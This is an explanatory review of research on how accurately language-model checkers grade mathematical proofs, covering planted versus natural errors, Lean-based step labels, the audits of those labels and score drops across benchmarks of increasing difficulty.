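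Repeating the question doesn't remove a bias like this. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, partly because the researchers had set the models to vary their answers very little. Taking the most common grade for each solution left its kappa at 0.45.

Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the model write a defence of every grade from 0 to 7 and then judge which defences hold up against the proof. The method adaptively assigns more of its 16 judgements to the grades that look most promising, and it breaks ties in favour of the lower grade. For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut the bias from +1.38 to +0.34. Most of the benefit seems to come from arguing for every grade. With Qwen3.5-27B, judging each defence five times (40 judgements in all) gave a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.57 for the adaptive method.

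### A machine-made extension

Planting errors by hand took four months, so the team also automated the process. Claude Opus 4.6 received a problem, its reference solution, the marking scheme and a target score for each part, and added errors to the proof to match those scores. It then criticised and revised its work for up to five rounds, stopping early if it approved the result twice in a row. This produced 200 solutions to problems from the 2025 and 2026 USAMO, the 2025 IMO and the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students.

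Experts regraded 50 of them. Their grades matched the intended ones exactly 67% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78, and about one in six differed by more than a point. Machine-planted errors seem to be a little easier to grade. On 48 machine-made solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems, the models' kappa was 0.07 higher than on the 48 made by people.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Outside mathematics, *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compares planted errors with real ones in code that describes computer chips. Twelve models reviewed the same designs, once with a real bug written by a language model and once with a planted bug. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), with about the same false-alarm rate. One suggested reason they missed fewer planted bugs is that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code that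 the model generated to look right.

Trojan-Bench suggests instead that planted errors can be harder for a model to catch than natural ones. Ospanov and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode off, on their USAMO solutions, which contain planted errors, and on ProofBench, whose errors are natural. Given the reference solution and marking scheme, the model had a kappa of 0.36 on the planted errors and 0.80 on the natural ones. The 9-billion-parameter version had kappas of 0.02 and 0.70. Some of this gap may come from the different problems and grades, because kappa tends to be higher when a set has many very good and very bad solutions, but the gap seems too large for that to explain all of it. When an expert removes one justification from a correct Olympiad proof, the error can be very hard to notice, whereas a swapped symbol is easy to see.

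A missed-error rate on planted errors can therefore be too low or too high, depending on who planted them and how. Making planted errors look realistic doesn't fully prevent this. In *CORRECT* (2025), a study of failures in systems of several cooperating models, expert labellers could barely tell planted errors from real ones. This suggests that the planted errors had few obvious artefacts, but a checker might still find one kind easier to catch than the other. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) gives a reason for caution. On multiplication problems, the planted errors covered nearly all of the models' own mistakes, but training on them still failed to teach the models to correct their own work.

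Planted errors have worked better for training checkers than for testing them. Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on their machine-made solutions and tested it on ProofBench. Its kappa rose from 0.70 to 0.79 with the aids and from 0.47 to 0.53 without them. The 27-billion-parameter model's kappa hardly changed, although its largest errors shrank. So a small checker can learn something about natural errors from planted ones, even if planted errors are a poor guide to how many natural errors it will miss.

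The main advantage of planting errors is that researchers can choose which errors to test. A researcher who wants to know whether checkers notice a misapplied theorem worth two points can make twenty such cases. Collecting that many from real solutions would mean having experts mark hundreds of proofs.

### LeanPRM: letting a program find the first failure

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program can check line by line. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used it to label natural errors without human markers:

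1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step has a sentence in ordinary mathematical English and a line of Lean that is supposed to do the same thing.
2. The model writes everything in one pass and never sees Lean's response, so it can't repair its mistakes.
3. Lean checks the formal lines in order. The steps before the first failure get the label "correct", and the failing step and everything after it get the label "wrong".
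4. A second model call reads the result. If every line passed, it confirms that the words match the Lean. If a line failed, it decides whether the mathematics or only the formal writing was at fault, and it may try once to repair the writing.

The checker that is being trained or tested sees only the English sentences.

One of the paper's examples is a six-step proof involving two elements $x$ and $y$ that can be multiplied and inverted. Conjugating $x$ by $y$ means forming $yxy^{-1}$. Step 5 asserts, without an argument, that this leaves $x$ unchanged:

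$$yxy^{-1}=x,\quad\text{which is the same as}\quad yx=xy.$$

That holds only if $x$ and $y$ commute, meaning $xy = yx$, and often they don't. Suppose $x$ swaps the first two of three cards and $y$ swaps the last two. Then $yxy^{-1}$ swaps the first and third cards, which is not what $x$ does. Lean can't accept the step without a proof that $x$ and $y$ commute. Steps 1 to 4 therefore get the label "correct" and steps 5 and 6 get "wrong", step 6 because it comes after the failure.

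The same example shows how the training reward works. For a flawed proof, the reward is

$$0.7\times(\text{share of correct steps accepted})\times(\text{share of wrong steps rejected})+0.3\times(\text{1 if the overall verdict is right}).$$

A checker that flags only step 6 accepts all four correct steps and rejects one of the two wrong ones, so it scores $0.7\times1\times0.5+0.3=0.65$. A checker that accepts every step scores 0.

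The full collection has 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them wrong, with about 152,000 step labels. Almost all the theorems come from two public collections, NuminaMath, which supplied 93% of the wrong proofs, and Lean-Workbook, which supplied 75% of the correct ones. Labeling every NuminaMath proof wrong and every other proof correct would match 85% of the verdicts. The researchers reduced this problem in training by balancing correct and wrong proofs within each source.

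They also had to remove proofs whose wording gave away the error, as in the PRMBench example. A filter dropped wrong proofs if the failing step contained phrases such as "does not follow". It removed 55.2% of the wrong proofs made with an earlier method, but only 2.3% of those made with the method described above. It missed some proofs that gave away the error, including one that needs a number larger than an arbitrary $N$, uses 1, and describes this as "the weak point of this attempted construction".

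### Sound mathematics that Lean rejects

A Lean line can fail even if the sentence beside it is true. One attempted proof that $2^d-1$ divides $2^n-1$ whenever $d$ divides $n$ uses the fact that $a-b$ divides $a^m-b^m$. This is correct, but the Lean line cited the fact from Lean's library in a form that the installed version didn't accept, so the step failed.

To find out how common this was, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read 100 proofs without seeing the labels. It gave usable answers for 99. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled wrong.

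In a second audit, Claude Opus 5 judged 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes. Four of the classes describe formal failures, such as misusing one of Lean's automatic tools, and the model judged 77% to 93% of the steps in those classes to be sound. The researchers therefore removed every proof whose first failure was in one of the four classes, 35.8% of the wrong proofs. They had already chosen their test set, so they also replaced the 30 of its 100 wrong proofs that had a formal failure.

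The other two classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds on inequalities, were the largest mathematical ones. In each, Opus judged 13 of the 30 flagged steps (43%) to be sound. The researchers kept both classes in the data because they think most of the steps judged sound were correct steps with a formal failure that the second model call mistook for a mathematical one.

The first audit gives a lower estimate. If its sample had the usual mix of classes, formal failures account for about 14 of the 20 proofs in which Opus found no error. The remaining 6 or so are a fifth of the other 30 proofs. The estimates can differ because a proof with a sound flagged step may contain an error somewhere else. Both samples are small, and a model that overlooks errors would make the labels look worse than they are. Still, the location of the first error is probably wrong in between a fifth and two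 fifths of the flawed proofs. The labels on correct proofs look far more reliable, so the data should measure false alarms better than missed errors.

### The 26 proofs that four frontier models mislabelled

LeanPRM-Bench, the test set, has 100 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones. A checker gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. A checker that accepted every step would therefore score 50%, slightly more than the 48.2% Qwen3-4B scored without extra training. After training on the LeanPRM data, Qwen3-4B scored 74.7%. The four frontier models scored between 71.7% and 80.3%.

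At those scores, each frontier model disagreed with the labels on about 39 to 57 of the 200 proofs. The audits suggest that 20 to 43 of the wrong proofs may have a misplaced label, so faulty labels could explain a large part of the disagreement. But Claude Opus 5 was the auditor and also one of the four models tested, so the audits aren't independent evidence about it.

GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1), each run once, all mislabelled the same 26 proofs. A longer-trained version of the 4-billion-parameter checker labelled 8 of these exactly as Lean did. One of the 8 proofs suggests an explanation other than the small model finding errors that the frontier models missed.

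The theorem is that any 1,985 different positive whole numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a fourth power. The proof classifies each number by whether the exponent of each of the nine possible prime factors is odd or even, which gives $2^9=512$ possible patterns. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is a perfect square. Step 5 is the claim that a set of $n$ such numbers contains at least $(n-512)/2$ separate pairs with matching patterns. Lean rejected the formal version of this step, and it is labeled an unjustified assumption.

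Step 5 is sound when stated in words, though. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a pattern, so the solver can set that pair aside and repeat. The process stops only when at most 512 numbers are left, which gives the stated number of pairs.

The real gap is in step 6, which lists the pairs by the square roots of their products and assumes that no two pairs share a root. But $1\times16$ and $2\times8$ are separate pairs with the same root, 4. The gap is easy to repair, because two such pairs give four numbers whose product is a fourth power, here $4^4$. The Lean version of step 5 also lists the pairs by their roots, which may be why it failed. Lean checked only the formal line, but the label applies the result to the written sentence, which makes a different claim.

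The label wrongly places the first error at step 5. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both placed it at step 6, where a careful reader would put it, and got no credit. The small checker flagged step 5 and got full credit. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 accepted every step, so they missed a real gap.

Another of the 8 proofs is unfinished. It has to find two numbers at which a sum of quadratics is zero, but it stops after nineteen steps, the last of which only names the sum of some coefficients. LeanPRM's rules count the last step of an unfinished proof as wrong. All four frontier models accepted all nineteen steps. Accepting an unfinished proof is a serious failure for a checker, but the prompt did not include the rule about last steps. A model that noticed the missing conclusion could reasonably have labelled every step correct and rejected only the proof as a whole, and it would still have failed the test.

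The small checker had learned these conventions from thousands of proofs made in the same way, mostly by the same model. On other proofs it did worse than the frontier models. Of the 128 proofs that all four frontier models labelled correctly, it mislabelled 12. In one of these, it accepted a false algebraic identity that all four had caught.

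## The same checkers on easier and harder problems

Test sets differ in their problems, solvers and labelling rules, and any of these differences can make a checker score lower on one set than on another. Pandit and colleagues compare the scores of checkers that did the same first-error task on both ProcessBench and Hard2Verify to show that Hard2Verify, their own set, is harder. The table adds scores on the easiest and hardest portions of ProcessBench, as collected in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025). All figures are balanced F1.

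| Checker | GSM8K portion | Omni-MATH portion | ProcessBench average | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9 | 43.0 | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 | 8.4 |

Every checker scores at least 33 points lower on Hard2Verify than it averages on ProcessBench. The largest PRM's score falls 16 points from grade-school problems to Omni-MATH, then another 34 from Omni-MATH to Hard2Verify, although both sets are supposed to be Olympiad-level. Omni-MATH is easier than that label suggests, since much of it comes from school and student-run contests, but the 34-point drop is large enough to justify looking for other causes.

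The checkers' ranking also changes. Llama-3.3-70B scores 16 points higher than Skywork-PRM-7B on ProcessBench but 6 points lower on Hard2Verify, where Llama accepted nearly everything. Balanced F1 falls almost to zero when a checker finds almost no errors.

### Five tests with five metrics

Late-2026 models seem to have escaped this drop. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran a group of checkers on five sets, but they used a different metric for each:

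- **LeanPRM-Bench:** the share of proofs in which the checker labels every step correctly.
- **Hard2Verify:** balanced accuracy on whole solutions.
- **ProcessBench:** balanced F1 on the first-error task, averaged over the four portions.
- **PRMBench:** the share of cases in which the checker finds the first wrong step.
- **IMO-GradingBench:** balanced accuracy on whole proofs, counting only fully correct ones as correct.

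| Checker | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
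| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 45.7 | 52.4 | 79.5 | 47.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |

The two scores in a row aren't directly comparable, because only ProcessBench requires the checker to locate the first error. Fable 5.1's scores of 86.0 on Hard2Verify and 84.7 on ProcessBench therefore don't show that the two are equally hard for it. When Pandit and colleagues tested GPT-5 on Hard2Verify, it scored 89.7 for balanced accuracy on whole solutions and 69.7 for balanced F1 on the first-error task. The largest Qwen PRM scored 66.8 and 37.3. The 2026 models might also score much lower on Hard2Verify if they had to locate the first error.

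Comparing models on the same benchmark is fairer, but the order of the four frontier models changes from one benchmark to the next. Opus 5 comes first on LeanPRM-Bench and last of the four on Hard2Verify. Sonnet 5 comes first on ProcessBench and last on LeanPRM-Bench and IMO-GradingBench. Much of this variation could be chance. The published margins, at most 1.4 points for these models, cover only how much scores vary when a model checks the same solutions again. Hard2Verify has just 42 fully correct solutions, so a balanced accuracy of 85 has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of solutions alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5-point deficit on ProcessBench is too large to be chance, though how the researchers ran the model may have contributed.

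The relative performance of the small checkers changes much more between benchmarks. Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 3 points on ProcessBench but trails it by 26 on IMO-GradingBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also had this small checker choose one of 16 proofs for each IMO-GradingBench problem. It chose a fully correct proof 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice, because it accepted about 79% of the proofs when only 30% were correct. The version trained on LeanPRM chose a fully correct proof 35.9% of the time. A high ProcessBench score is therefore poor evidence that a checker can judge Olympiad proofs.

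Some of the low scores reflect answer formatting rather than mathematical ability. Untrained Qwen3-4B scores 37.1 on Hard2Verify, where accepting everything would score 50, probably because an answer in the wrong format counts as a mistake. Among the checkers trained on LeanPRM, the 4-billion-parameter one scores 72.8 on Hard2Verify and the 8-billion-parameter one 66.7. But the smaller one gave unreadable answers for 2% of the solutions and the larger one for 9%. On readable answers alone, the smaller one scored 75.1 and the larger one 74.7.

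### What changes along with difficulty

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify differ in at least five ways that could affect a first-error score.

| | ProcessBench, GSM8K | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Grade-school | Contests of mixed difficulty | Recent Olympiads |
| Solvers | Twelve open models from 2024 or earlier | Eight of the same models | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
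| Average steps | About 5 | About 7 to 9 | 9.3 |
| Final answer to compare | Yes | Yes | For about a fifth of solutions |
| Missing justification | An error if it affects validity | An error if it affects validity | An error |

The number of steps is nearly the same in Omni-MATH and Hard2Verify, so it can't explain much of the drop in scores between them. But a step in an Olympiad proof may contain more argument, and none of the scores adjust for that.

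The two benchmarks differ more in whether their problems have final answers than Pandit and colleagues suggest. Pandit's team counts 10.3% of ProcessBench as open-ended, which covers the Omni-MATH problems outside the subset that rules can mark. But many of those problems do have answers, and Gao and colleagues left them out of the subset because the answers were awkward to compare. Zheng and colleagues also needed a reference answer for every solution, since they balanced the set between solutions with right and wrong answers. Still, the lack of a final answer probably isn't the main cause of the checkers' drop in performance on harder problems. Within the Omni-MATH portion, PRMs located errors about as well in solutions with right answers as in those with wrong ones.

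Hard2Verify's stricter labels must account for some of the drop in scores from ProcessBench. If a step is true but unsupported, a checker that follows ProcessBench's rule may accept it and lose credit on Hard2Verify. The two trained versions of Qwen3-4B give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The version trained on LeanPRM's stricter labels scores 8.1 points lower than the version trained on PRM800K on ProcessBench, but 9.7 points higher on Hard2Verify. The training sets differ in other ways too, so the labelling rule may explain only part of these gaps.

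### Varying the problem, the solver and the checker separately

The other two differences, harder problems and stronger solvers, usually occur together. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues separated them. They collected 2,347 mathematics problems with known answers, from GSM8K to AIME, and had 15 models write 64 solutions to each. They measured a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it. Every model then checked eight of each solver's solutions to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible, and judged each solution as a whole.

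When the problems were sorted by difficulty into four equal groups, checkers accepted more of the correct solutions on easier problems, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. The written checks suggest that checkers accept fewer correct solutions on harder problems because they often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they reject correct work when their own solution is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the checks in which GPT-4o rejected a correct solution contained such a mistake.

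The solver had a much larger effect on missed errors. This comparison used only the problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so that all the solvers' errors came from the same problems. Qwen2.5-72B missed the errors in 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. Stronger solvers contradicted themselves less and made fewer basic slips, so their wrong solutions had fewer obvious faults.

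That change alone is big enough to produce a drop like the one between ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. If a checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones falls from 68% to 17%, its balanced F1 falls from 77 to 29. The same checker, Qwen2.5-72B, fell from 61 to 16 between the two benchmarks. A drop of this size therefore doesn't require harder problems, but because the tasks are different, the comparison doesn't show how much of the benchmark drop came from the solvers.

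Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the solver effect. If the key to a problem is wrong, a correct solution is counted as an error, and a checker that accepts it appears to have missed one. A strong solver makes fewer real errors, so these cases make up a larger share of its apparent errors. But they can't explain most of the result. If the checker really misses 32% of errors by either solver and accepts 95% of correct solutions, about 81% of Qwen3-32B's apparent errors would have to be correct solutions for the checker to appear to miss 83% of them. Qwen2.5-72B may also be more lenient towards another Qwen model, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

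The effect of the checker's own ability depended on the problems:

- **Hard problems**, which the 15 models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as checkers.
- **Medium problems**, with an average success rate of 40% to 50%. Better solvers were steadily better checkers. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with about 70% for a model that solved half.
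- **Easy problems**, with an average success rate above 90%. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points.

These results come from models that don't reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, and these did reject more wrong solutions as the problems got easier. Like the other models, they missed more errors when the solver was stronger. Most leading checkers now reason at length, so the two Qwen3 models are probably a better guide to them.

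The labels for correct solutions are also less reliable on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, but experts found that such solutions contain a wrong step much more often on hard problems. In ProcessBench, the share of right-answer solutions with a flaw is 3.5% for GSM8K and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of sound solutions and 40% of flawed ones with right answers at every difficulty level. Its apparent false-alarm rate would rise from 6% on GSM8K to 23% on Omni-MATH, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

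### Reading 90 apparent false alarms

Part of *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* examines how often such false alarms are real errors. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, checked solutions by Llama-3.1-70B one step at a time. The researchers took 90 solutions that had the right final answer but at least one flagged step, and read the first flagged step in each. The solutions came from MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench, chosen as easier, medium and hard sets. (Another passage in the paper names GPQA, a graduate-level science test, instead of AMC.)

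| What the flagged step contained | Solutions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An error that the solution never corrected | 32 | 35.6 |
| An error that the solution later corrected | 8 | 8.9 |
| Sound reasoning | 21 | 23.3 |
| A plan or a restatement of the problem | 17 | 18.9 |
| Text cut in a misleading place | 12 | 13.3 |

Grading against an answer key would count all 90 as false alarms, but 40 of them (44.4%) were real errors. One problem involves two circles, each tangent to an axis at the origin, and the task is to find the slope of the line through their two intersection points. The solver discards the origin because it is "not the intersection point of the two circles", although both circles pass through it. The other point, $(200/29,\ 80/29)$, is correct, and the line from the origin to it has the right slope, $2/5$.

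In another solution, a lost line break joined two separate equations, $\log_{1/2}(\sin\theta)=\frac12$ and $\log_{1/2}(\sin\theta)=1$, into what looked like one false statement. The checker flagged the step, but the error came from how the text was divided.

The audit confirms that final-answer labels overstate false alarms. It can't show whether the overstatement is greater on harder problems, because the paper doesn't give separate results for the three sets. The readers also knew that the checker had objected to each step, which may have made them more likely to find fault with the step.

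The same paper's ProcessBench results are better evidence about difficulty. The paper compares a single call that reads the whole solution with a method that checks each step separately, eight times, and takes a majority vote. Solutions average 7.56 steps, so the second method takes about 60 calls per solution.

| Checker | Method | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | One call | 68.3 | 40.4 | 27.9 |
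| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Each step, eight votes | 80.1 | 70.4 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | One call | 83.9 | 67.7 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Each step, eight votes | 86.6 | 80.3 | 6.3 |
| QwQ-32B | One call | 79.5 | 69.4 | 10.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Each step, eight votes | 85.0 | 78.0 | 7.0 |

The problems, solutions and labels are identical in each pair of rows, so the smaller drop must come from the extra checking. With that checking, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's drop is about the same as the 6 points estimated for a single human expert. At least for reasoning models, much of the drop on harder problems therefore comes from too little checking rather than an inability to follow the mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't reason at length, improved on both portions when it checked steps separately, but its drop grew from 14 points to 17.

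When the researchers had checkers choose the best of eight solutions, judging whole solutions worked better on difficult problems and judging steps worked better on easier ones. A step-by-step checker gives low scores to many solutions with right answers. That does little harm if six of the eight have right answers, but if only one does, the checker may not choose it.

### Correct warnings that solvers ignore

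*Precise but Uncoupled* (July 2026) compares two ways of using copies of gpt-oss-120b across the ten difficulty levels of Omni-MATH-2. One is a pipeline of a planner, a solver and a reviewer, and the reviewer can send an answer back. The other is a discussion in which three copies work on a shared answer and must all approve it before submitting it.

The main measure of checking is reviewer precision, the share of the reviewer's warnings that are about wrong answers. Precision in the pipeline was 86.1% overall and between 81% and 87% on levels 6 to 9, so the warnings seem about as reliable on hard problems as on the whole set.

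But precision also depends on how many answers are wrong, as it did on AIME, where errors were rare. The solver makes more mistakes on harder levels, so a reviewer that was equally good at every level should be more precise on the harder ones. If its precision stays steady instead, it may be raising more false alarms or missing more errors. Precision also doesn't measure how many wrong answers the reviewer approved.

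In the study's clearest result, the pipeline changed its next answer after only 32% to 37% of correct warnings on levels 6 to 9, compared with 93% to 96% in the discussion. Over all levels, a correct warning led to a right answer 5.1% of the time in the pipeline and 28.6% in the discussion. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each warning cut the share of changed answers from 33.6% to 17.5%. The pipeline changed its answer after correct warnings about as often on hard problems as it did overall, so the low response to warnings seems to come from the design rather than from difficulty.

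Ignoring warnings also protects right answers. When the reviewer wrongly objected to one, the pipeline kept it 92% of the time and the discussion kept it 71% of the time. The discussion solved more problems overall, 89.2% against 85.2%. But in a smaller test with Gemma 3 27B as both solver and reviewer, the pipeline solved more, 65.6% against 58.7%, even though it acted on only 9% of correct warnings and the discussion acted on 74%.

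The labels were less certain on the hardest problems. Three models judged the same submitted answers, and each pair disagreed on 3% to 6% of them overall. They disagreed on 5% to 10% at levels 7 to 10, counting only the pipeline and discussion.

### Which claims about difficulty hold up

There is good evidence that checkers reject correct work more often on harder problems. Labels based on final answers exaggerate the effect, but it also appears in ProcessBench, where experts read the steps. There, GPT-4o, o1-mini and other checkers raised more false alarms on Omni-MATH than on the easier GSM8K.

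The evidence that checkers miss more errors because problems are harder is weaker than the evidence that stronger solvers' errors are harder to catch. The result for stronger solvers held for nearly every checker when the problems stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues found the effect of harder problems only for the two reasoning models. ProcessBench scores on wrong solutions do fall as problems get harder, but a checker can lose credit if it correctly rejects a solution but names the wrong step, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean it missed more errors.

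The drop from 78.3 to 37.3 does not isolate the effect of difficulty, because the solvers and the labelling rules also changed. It is more reasonable as a warning to users. People tend to give their hardest problems to their strongest solvers and to want every step justified, so these changes will often occur together in practice.
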